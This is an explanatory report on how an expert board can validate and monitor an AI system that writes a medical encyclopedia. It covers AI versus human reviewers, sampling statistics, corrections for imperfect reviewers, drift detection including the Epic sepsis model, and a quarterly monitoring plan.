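A board could avoid some of these arguments by having experts agree on a set of questions and answers in advance, then scoring the system against them. This makes validation quick and repeatable, but the answer key will contain the experts' mistakes.

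The ratings that Kim and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how often experts are wrong. If two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. The scientists disagreed on about 14% of the criticisms, so on average each was wrong on at least 7%, plus any that both got wrong. Error rates will differ for other experts and questions, but an answer key that one person wrote and nobody checked could easily have several wrong answers in every hundred.

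Errors in the answer key matter more as the system improves. Suppose the encyclopedia's board asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drug safety, the key is wrong on 70, and the system is right 98% of the time. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the system and the key will disagree on about 87 questions. The key will be wrong on 69 of these and the system on 18 or 19. The board would report an accuracy of 91%, and nearly four-fifths of the errors it listed would be mistakes in its own key.

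Experts and an AI system can make the same mistake. If both learned a wrong answer from the same old textbook, they will agree, and a better system that gives the right answer would lose a point.

To correct errors in the key, the board can have another expert look at each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the key. It should also recheck a random selection of the questions on which the system and the key agree, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the system's score but never lower it. The board should publish which version of the key it used, since a correction to the key can raise the score even though the system hasn't changed.

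### Can AI reviewers help?

AI reviewers could ease the shortage of expert time, and Kim and colleagues tested how good they are. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model read the version of a paper that the journal's reviewers had seen, and any supplementary files and code, then wrote at most five criticisms. The models could search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites so the models couldn't find the published paper or its reviews. The scientists who rated the criticisms also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

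| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of what they wrote was useful. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

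The limit of five criticisms might explain part of this, because it lets a reviewer leave out the trivial ones, whereas half of the human reviews made seven points or more. However, when Kim and colleagues later let a newer model, GPT-5.4, make up to 15 criticisms, around 95% were still useful. An AI model judged them in that test, so the result isn't conclusive.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods and for reading the code. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 flagged that a central formula in the text didn't clearly match the algorithm and the code, which no other reviewer had checked. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes so long.

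The three AI models together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers made. They raised more, about 59%, of the points that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported. Newer models may not do much better. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same material, Claude Opus 4.7 found 39.0% of the best human criticisms, and the older Opus 4.5 found 38.4%.

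The scientists' most common complaint was that AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but said that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, keep them internally and nobody expects them in a paper. AI reviewers also claimed that things were missing when they weren't, and somebody has to check each of these claims. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 accused a study of air pollution in China of ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper has an equation that corrects for it.

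Kirgis and colleagues let their agent send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later pointed out, including a general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

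An AI reviewer could read far more of the encyclopedia's entries than nine experts can and send them the suspicious ones. The experts would still need to read entries it hadn't flagged to find out what it misses.

### Would a model from another company catch more?

An AI reviewer is least useful if it runs on the same model that wrote the text. Suppose the model wrongly learned in training that a certain drug is safe for people with kidney disease. A second copy may catch a slip, such as a dose that doesn't match the cited source. But it has the same parameters, so when it checks the claim about kidney disease against what it has learned, the claim will look correct.

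A popular remedy is to use a reviewer model from a different company, which should help with mistakes that come from one company's training methods. But the companies train their models on much of the same public text, so where the medical literature is wrong or out of date, all the models may make the same mistakes.

The benefit of adding a reviewer depends on how much the reviewers' misses overlap. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 40% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, 16% of the errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 40% will get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

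The study of *Nature* papers suggests that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap substantially. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism by one reviewer of a paper with every criticism by another, and counted a match when both reviewers made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms matched when both reviewers were AI models, compared with about 3% when both were human. The three AI models came from different companies.

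Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers made about four criticisms each and the humans about nine. If two reviewers share one criticism, that is one match in 16 pairs (6%) when each made four, but one in 81 (1%) when each made nine. Even with only four criticisms each, though, an overlap of 21% means about three or four matching pairs, so the models largely made the same criticisms.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They asked 12 models from four providers to suggest scientific hypotheses, and the models' ideas converged. They link this to training on human preferences, which favours familiar answers.

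This evidence is all indirect, because models that raise the same points don't necessarily overlook the same errors. A direct test would be to plant errors in AI-written text and compare what each reviewer misses. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a small trial of this kind, in which models from two vendors judged the same work differently but neither proved better. A second vendor's model is probably worth having, since it costs little compared with an expert's time, but a board shouldn't treat agreement between the two models as independent confirmation.

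The low overlap between human reviewers is more encouraging for boards. Only about a quarter of one journal reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper, so a second human reader may notice quite different problems from the first.

### Why experts miss errors

Experts miss errors because they run out of time, don't know enough about the subject, or are reading text that lacks the information they need. Knowing the cause is useful because more time won't help a cardiologist who is checking an entry on skin disease.

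Members of the encyclopedia's board have half an hour to look for errors. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent just under two hours on each paper and still missed most of the major errors. The scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues took about seven minutes on each one. At that pace, a board member could check four claims properly in half an hour, but a long entry may contain dozens. Some checks take much longer. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read one research paper and two hours to do one data analysis.

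None of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others, so we can't tell from them how many more errors reviewers would catch with an extra hour. A board could test this with its own members, and might well find that reading fewer entries more slowly is a better use of its 150 hours.

**Lack of expertise.** *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, a randomised trial, found that papers improved more when a specialist in research methods joined the usual reviewers. Suggesting a reporting checklist to reviewers had no significant effect.

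A distinguished career doesn't make up for lacking the right specialty. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted the quality of a review. These reviewers all worked for one specialist journal, so the study compares people who already knew the field. It also relied on editors' opinions and didn't count errors. Still, it suggests that companies should test candidates for a board on sample entries rather than rely on their titles.

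If a summary leaves out a trial that found no benefit, an expert who doesn't already know about the trial can't tell that it is missing. Experts also can't tell from the text which experiments an AI system ran and dropped, which is why logs and code made such a difference to the classifier that Luo and colleagues tested. More time and better experts help little with these omissions. Reviewers need access to the records, or a separate search of the literature that doesn't start from the entry's own citations.

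A board can use planted errors to find out whether it lacks time, expertise or access. Suppose its members miss 20 of 30 planted errors. The board could first give the same readers another hour with those entries, then pass what they still miss to a specialist in the subject, and finally give the specialist the search logs and sources. If the readers find 12 of the 20 in the extra hour, the board is short of time. If most of the 20 are found only with the logs and sources, the board should negotiate for better access before it recruits anyone else. Each round has to include some entries with no planted errors, because readers who know that something is wrong will look harder than they normally do.

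## How much can a sample of reviewed entries show?

A random sample of 300 entries can show that serious errors aren't common in the example encyclopedia, but not that they are rare. The board also has to allow for errors its experts overlook, and it can estimate how many there are. In the calculations below, a faulty entry is one with at least one serious error.

### A sample with no errors

Suppose the experts pick 300 entries at random, giving every entry the same chance, and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all entries is faulty, the chance that all 300 are sound is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p is 1%, meaning 10,000 of the million entries are faulty, the board would still get a clean sample about 5% of the time. Higher fault rates make a clean sample less likely, so statisticians call 1% the upper limit on the fault rate at 95% confidence.

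The rule of three is a shortcut to this limit:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

Here n is the number of entries in a clean sample, and the rule works well when n is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The true rate may be far below the upper limit, or zero. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make these side effects look more frequent than they are. The rule also applies to subgroups. If 40 of the 300 entries are about children's medicine and all 40 are sound, the upper limit for that subject is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. A board that wants to vouch for the children's entries therefore needs a separate, larger sample of them.

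All this assumes that the experts notice every error. When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered. Suppose the encyclopedia's experts catch 40% of faulty entries, which is somewhat better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did with planted errors. The limit then becomes:

3 ÷ (300 × 0.40) = 2.5%, or 25,000 entries.

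For the 40 children's entries, it rises to about 19%.

The rule also assumes that the entries are independent. Suppose that, to save time, the experts choose 30 drugs at random and read ten entries about each. If the system wrote all ten entries about a drug from the same source, they may all be right or all be wrong. In the extreme case, the board has made only 30 independent checks, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 1%.

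### A sample with some errors

If the experts find three faulty entries among the 300, the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), gives an error rate of 1% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, so the range starts below zero. If they find none, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the board could be certain that the encyclopedia had no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this formula for samples smaller than a few hundred. In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items, and less often with fewer.

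The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, gives a range of 0.3% to 2.9% for three faulty entries in 300. That is about 3,400 to 29,000 faulty entries in the whole encyclopedia.

Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many entries. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such studies, gives the example of a Swedish team that expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions. The team calculated that it needed 2,000 admissions to measure the rate to within one percentage point. Reading 2,000 entries would take the encyclopedia's board 1,000 hours, or nearly seven quarters.

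### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

Experts miss faulty entries and also flag some sound ones. If the board knows how often they do each, it can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. The flagged entries are a mixture:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the faulty entries that the experts catch, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives:

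true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen worked out this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Suppose the encyclopedia's experts flag 12 of the 300 entries, or 4%, with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99. The estimated true rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.39, or about 7.7%, nearly twice the flagged rate.

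If 7.7% of the 300 entries are faulty, about 23 are faulty and 277 are sound. The experts catch 40% of the faulty entries, or about nine, and wrongly flag 1% of the sound ones, or about three. They therefore flag about 12 entries in total and miss about 14 faulty ones.

The flagged rate can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the encyclopedia's figures, missed faults and false alarms cancel out when about 1.6% of entries are faulty. If only 0.5% were faulty, the experts would flag about 1.2%, and most of their flags would be false alarms.

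Sometimes the corrected rate is below zero. According to Epitools, an online calculator for epidemiologists, this is a sign that the result doesn't fit the assumed sensitivity and specificity. For example, experts with a specificity of 0.99 should wrongly flag about three of 300 sound entries. If they flag none, they were either lucky or less prone to false alarms than the board assumed.

The 7.7% estimate is less precise than it looks. Because the sample is small, the Wilson interval for the flagged rate runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, which implies a true rate between about 3% and 15%. Even that range assumes the board knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. The estimate would fall to 2.7% with a specificity of 0.97 and rise to 10% with perfect specificity. Specificity matters this much because most entries are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes several flags.

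The board can remove most false alarms by having a second expert re-read the 12 flagged entries, which takes only six hours. If she confirms nine, the board can treat the specificity as 1 and divide the confirmed rate, 3%, by the sensitivity to get an estimated error rate of 7.5%. This works as long as she doesn't dismiss real errors.

Sensitivity is harder to establish. If the board plants 30 errors and the experts find 12, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 25% and 58%. With nine confirmed errors in 300 entries, the corrected error rate could be between about 5% and 12%, before allowing for chance variation in which entries were sampled.

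The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. When that value is 0.39, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the estimate by about 2.6 points. If the experts caught only 10% of faulty entries, the same error would shift the estimate by 11 points.

Applying a reviewer's accuracy on one set of material to another is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the reviewer's verdicts depend only on whether an item is right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the verdicts depended on more than that. An AI judge, Mistral Large, marked two other models' answers to the same biology questions. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, which is hardly better than guessing. In one comparison,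 using one model's figures for both made the better model look worse. Human experts may vary less, but the board should still plant errors in the encyclopedia's own entries, and do so again if the company changes the model.

### Two readers of the same entries

Two readers can estimate how many errors they both missed, and they don't need to plant any errors to do it. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) describes the method for misprints in a book, and ecologists use much the same method to count wild animals.

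Suppose two of the board's experts read the same 150 entries without consulting each other. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same, so together they have found 16. The second expert found six of the first one's 12 errors, which is half. If she also found half of all the errors, her 10 are half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The experts therefore probably missed about four errors. By the same estimate, the first reader found roughly 60% of all the errors and the second found roughly 50%.

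With so few errors, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If the experts had shared five errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17. If they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero, as Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* points out. Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) proves that the estimate is reliable when there are many errors and the readers are independent, but for two readers like these, its theorem gives no guarantee for a text with only 20 errors.

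The assumption of independence, which Polya called essential, is a bigger problem. Suppose the 150 entries contain another 20 errors that neither expert can notice because both learned the same outdated advice. The experts would still find 12 and 10 errors, with six in common, and the formula would still give 20. The board could not tell from these counts that the true total was 40 and that the experts had missed 24 errors instead of four.

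The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to find than others, because both readers tend to catch the easy ones. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) notes that most readers spot "adn" more easily than a misspelling in the title of a German journal. He tested a simple model that assumes all errors are equally easy to find. In one example, readers caught 90% of errors on average, but some errors were much harder to find than others. After two readings, about twice as many errors remained as the model predicted, and after four, 22 times as many.

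Tierney suggests sorting errors into groups that are about equally hard to find. The encyclopedia's board could make separate estimates for wrong doses, unsupported claims and missing trials, though it might need several quarters' results to have enough errors in each group. With more readers, the board could also look at how quickly the number of new errors falls with each added reader, as *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) does for databases. If the fifth reader still finds as many new errors as the fourth, many probably remain.

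Other problems make the estimate too high. False alarms raise one reader's count without raising the number of errors both found, so the board should check the flags before using the formula. Readers who look for different things also inflate the estimate. A cardiologist and a statistician might flag few of the same errors because each ignores what the other notices, even if together they have found nearly everything. The board should give both readers the same instructions, and treat the result as a likely minimum when they have similar training.

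### Rare errors

Suppose one entry in 10,000 confuses milligrams with micrograms and recommends a dose a thousand times too high. That makes 100 dangerous entries in the encyclopedia. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them.

By the rule of three, the board would have to read about 30,000 random entries to have a 95% chance of finding one. That is 100 quarterly samples, or 25 years of work. The table shows how slowly the upper limit falls, assuming every sample is clean and the encyclopedia doesn't change.

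| Random entries read | Time needed | Upper limit if experts catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 months | 1% (10,000 entries) | 2.5% (25,000 entries) |
| 1,200 | 1 year | 0.25% (2,500 entries) | 0.63% (6,250 entries) |
| 6,000 | 5 years | 0.05% (500 entries) | 0.13% (1,250 entries) |
| 30,000 | 25 years | 0.01% (100 entries) | 0.03% (250 entries) |

Measuring how often a rare fault occurs takes even more work than finding one example. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take about 10 million random tests.

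### Sampling by risk

If errors cluster, the board can find more of them by reading the entries likely to contain them. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave three small language models many versions of the same school maths problems, changing only the names and numbers. For one problem about coloured balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction in the question was 2/7. The researchers started with random versions, noted which ones the model got wrong, then repeatedly tested more like them. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer tests than random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. But a computer can mark maths answers instantly, and the researchers left out problems on which a model failed too rarely to measure.

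The encyclopedia's board can use simpler signs of risk, such as an entry's subject, the age of its sources or warnings from an AI reviewer. For example, if 5% of the entries are about children's doses or drug interactions, the board could take half of its sample from these.

| | Share of the encyclopedia | Entries read | Faulty entries found | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk entries | 5% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
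| Other entries | 95% | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The experts found 18 faulty entries. A random sample of 300 would have contained only about seven at these rates, so the company has more errors to correct and more clues about their causes. But 18 out of 300 is 6%, which is far too high for the encyclopedia as a whole because half of the sample came from its worst 5%. To get the overall rate, the board has to weight each group by its share of the encyclopedia:

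0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%

A press release that gave the 6% as the encyclopedia's error rate would imply 60,000 faulty entries instead of 24,000. A sample could also understate the error rate if a company lets the board read mainly its best entries.

Even after reweighting, this sample gives a slightly less precise overall rate than 300 random entries would. Only 150 of the readings cover the other 95% of the encyclopedia, so one more faulty entry there would raise the estimate by 0.6 percentage points. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of language models, where reweighted estimates vary widely when a few failures carry most of the weight and can miss failures that the sampling method rarely produces.

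Choosing entries by risk can make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise if the signs of risk are good. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, using programs that sort images or records into categories. They divided the items into groups and, within each group, checked more of those that seemed likely to be misclassified. For a program that reads handwritten digits and gets about 1% wrong, this cut the average squared error of the estimate to about a ninth of that from random sampling. In a test on breast cancer data, choosing by a poor sign of risk alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

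Reweighting can't correct for entries that had no chance of selection. If the board never reads entries on skin disease because they seem safe, it won't find faults in them. The board should also record each entry's chance of selection, because nobody can work out the weights afterwards without those chances.

A reasonable compromise would be to pick 200 entries at random and 100 by risk, and to report the two results separately. If experts found no errors in the 200 random entries, the upper limit on the share of faulty entries would be 1.5%, or 3.75% if the experts catch 40% of faulty entries. Reviewing 300 random entries would give a stronger guarantee, but the 100 picked by risk would probably reveal more errors that could hurt a patient.

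## How can a board notice that a system has got worse?

A board can notice that a system has got worse by repeating the same test and checking whether the results have fallen by more than chance would explain. The example encyclopedia's experts check only 300 entries a quarter, so their results vary a lot by chance, and they would usually miss a doubling of the error rate. They would do better with a set of secret test questions and a rule that the company must warn them before it changes the system.

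### What makes a system worse

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time. It has four main causes, some of which are easier for a board to see than others.

| Cause | Example from the encyclopedia | What the board can see without being told |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The company switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes with doses | Different answers to the same questions, but not the reason |
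| Changed sources | A publisher withdraws its journals from the system's collection | Some citations stop appearing in new entries |
| Changed users | Patients start reading entries written for specialists | Very little, because the company holds the usage records |
| Changed facts | A regulator withdraws a drug | Nearly everything, because the news is public |

When the users change, the text is as accurate as before but may no longer be good enough for the people who read it. When the facts change, the experts may know before the company does. The company may not know about a new model version if its supplier updates the model without notice.

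Drift can happen even when the model hasn't changed. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to medical AI for clinicians, lists causes including new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in how hospitals code diagnoses. Models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already failed to notice that a model was performing badly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone independent had evaluated it.

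In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis model. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, leaving out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model identified only 33% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

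This gap isn't evidence of drift, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Nobody had tested the model earlier with the Michigan definition, so the study couldn't show whether the model had got worse or had always been this bad.

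*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the doctors and nurses who used the model hadn't noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time and couldn't judge its accuracy across thousands of patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The new version's area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis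 cases at one site.

The new version still raises many false alarms. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

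A model can also change the evidence that people use to judge it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that clinicians act on predictions to prevent the predicted harm, and if they succeed, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues worried that an alert might instead make the model look more accurate, by prompting a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. They found it reassuring that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch. The encyclopedia could have a similar problem if other websites copied a wrong dose from it, because a reviewer who looked up the dose would find several sources that agreed.

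### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals say they test their predictive models, but many don't test all of them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 79% of hospitals with such models evaluated or monitored them after launch in 2024, though some did so for only a few models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and found that 53% monitored most or all of their models after launch. About a third did not check most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor them.

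Even these figures may be too favourable, because only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and they described their own practices. *From Algorithm to Bedside* claims that most medical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. That claim and the survey figures could both be true if what many hospitals call monitoring is fairly superficial.

The survey's questions about testing also covered only predictive models, not the generative AI that writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025, up from 32% a year earlier.

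### What boards can copy from clinical trials

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is running. They recommend whether the sponsor, usually a drug company, should continue, modify or stop the trial, as Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. Like an advisory board, the committee only advises, but it has stricter procedures.

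The committee works under a charter. According to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), a charter usually covers who the members are, how often they meet, how many must attend, what the reports look like and what the committee may recommend. These things are much easier to agree on before anyone has seen a bad result.

The committee also discusses interim results in private. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the members first meet the sponsor, then discuss the data with only an independent statistician present, and finally give the sponsor their recommendations. A sponsor who saw the interim data could change the trial to fit the results. At an FDA meeting, a speaker described a trial of HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis,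 in which the company's vice president for research sat in on the closed session and saw the interim data.

The encyclopedia's board needs to keep its list of entries private for a similar reason. If the company learns early which 300 entries the experts are reading, it can correct those and leave the other 999,700 unchanged. The experts should finish their count before the company sees the list.

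Trial statisticians decide in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop a trial early. Each time a committee looks at the data, it has another chance of seeing a difference that is only luck. Under one common rule, the committee therefore stops a trial at an early look only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 times.

A drug trial's committee can compare outcomes, such as deaths, between patients who get the drug and a control group who don't. The encyclopedia's board can't make that comparison, because nobody records what happens to a patient after a doctor reads an entry, and there is no matched group of doctors who don't use the encyclopedia. The board has to count errors instead, most of which never hurt anyone.

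### What boards can copy from banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance, SR 11-7, telling banks to have people who hadn't built a model validate it, to monitor the model in use, and to compare its predictions with what happened.

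On 17 April 2026, regulators withdrew SR 11-7, the model risk guidance for banks that people still cite as a template for AI. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among several documents that new guidance replaced. The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. Regulators do plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

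Separating the people who build a model from those who validate it is still a good idea. The new guidance also covers how to validate products bought from other companies, which would matter to an encyclopedia that runs on a rented model.

Banks eventually record whether each borrower repays or defaults, an advantage that the encyclopedia's board lacks. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes going further in medicine by checking a model's predictions continuously as new patients' results arrive. A board can't do this when its system writes text that nobody later compares with an outcome.

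### Is the change real or just chance?

Suppose the encyclopedia's experts find six faulty entries among 300 in one quarter and 12 among 300 in the next. The error rate seems to have doubled, from 2% to 4%. A standard test divides the difference by the amount that two such samples typically differ by chance:

z = (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/300 + 1/300)) = 0.02 ÷ 0.0139 ≈ 1.4

The 0.03 is the error rate for the two quarters combined. By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would still appear about 15% of the time. The experts would have needed to find at least 15 faulty entries in the second quarter for the rise to be significant.

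The encyclopedia may have got worse even if two quarterly samples show no significant difference. If the true error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, two samples of 300 entries would show a significant difference only about 30% of the time. To raise this to 80%, a common target, the board would need to read about 1,140 entries each quarter, which would take 570 hours instead of 150.

False alarms are a problem too. If nothing changes and the board runs four independent tests a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

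1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The board could cut this to 5% by using a stricter significance level of about 1.3% for each test, but its chance of detecting a doubling in any one quarter would fall from 30% to about 15%.

The board can improve detection without extra reading by comparing each quarter with a whole year of earlier results. If the experts found 24 faulty entries among 1,200 in the first year, then 12 among the next 300 would give a z of about 2.0, which is just significant. The chance of detecting a doubling of the fault rate rises to about half. This works only if the system was stable during that first year.

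All these tests also assume that the experts are equally good at finding errors each time. If new members join and the board catches 60% of faulty entries instead of 40%, the count will rise from six to nine even though the encyclopedia hasn't changed. The board can check for this by planting errors every quarter.

### Asking the same questions again

A fixed set of test questions can detect smaller changes than fresh samples can, because a new sample may happen to contain harder entries and a fixed set can't. Suppose the board puts 500 questions to the system that writes the encyclopedia, and it gets 20 wrong. After an update, it gets eight of those right but gets 20 others wrong, so the total rises to 32. Only the answers that changed matter:

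z = (20 − 8) ÷ √(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3

The rise from 20 to 32 is significant. If the board had used 500 different questions each time, the same rise would have given a z of only 1.7. To allow for chance variation in the answers, the board should ask each question several times and use the most common answer.

The board's test questions have to stay secret, which is difficult because the company can see whatever anyone sends to its system. Its engineers might fix the answers to those questions without meaning to cheat, since correcting known mistakes is part of their job. The board can replace a fifth of the questions each year and tell the company only the total score. If the system does much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

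The board also needs to keep the answer key current, because a correct answer can become wrong, for example when a regulator withdraws a drug.

### A monitoring plan

The board could do all of this and some fresh sampling within its 150 hours a quarter. The fresh sampling is needed because a fixed set of questions can't reveal problems with subjects it doesn't cover.

| Task | Work each quarter | Hours |
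|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | Ask 500 questions, review the changed answers and update the key | 20 |
| Random sample | Read 200 new random entries | 100 |
| Warning signs | Read 40 entries chosen because of complaints or other signs of risk | 20 |
| Planted errors | Read 20 entries with planted errors, mixed in with the others | 10 |

Complaints should go to the board as well as the company. The board should count them per thousand readers, because a growing audience will complain more even if the entries are no worse. A sudden rise is worth investigating, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system hasn't got worse. Readers can report a dead link or an outdated dose they happen to know about, but the experience of hospital staff who used Epic's model shows how little people may notice from individual cases.

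The company should tell the board before it changes the model, its instructions or its sources. It should also keep the old version running long enough for the board to run the test questions on both. The four health systems made a similar comparison when they scored patients with both versions of the sepsis model. If the company rents its model, its contract should require the supplier to give the same notice.

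The board and the company should also agree in advance on what triggers a full new validation. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting medical AI, includes an example with specific numbers. The people responsible for the model review it every quarter, and validate it again if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or the area under the curve falls below 0.72. For the encyclopedia, the triggers could be:

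- the company replaces or retrains the model
- the company changes more than 10% of its sources, or opens the encyclopedia to a new kind of reader
- the system does significantly worse on the secret questions
- the experts find eight or more faulty entries in the random sample of 200, when the usual number is four
- two years pass without a full validation.

If the usual rate really is 2%, the experts would find eight or more faulty entries by chance in about 5% of quarters, or about once every five years. If the rate doubled, their chance of finding that many would be slightly better than even in any one quarter, and about 80% at least once in two quarters.

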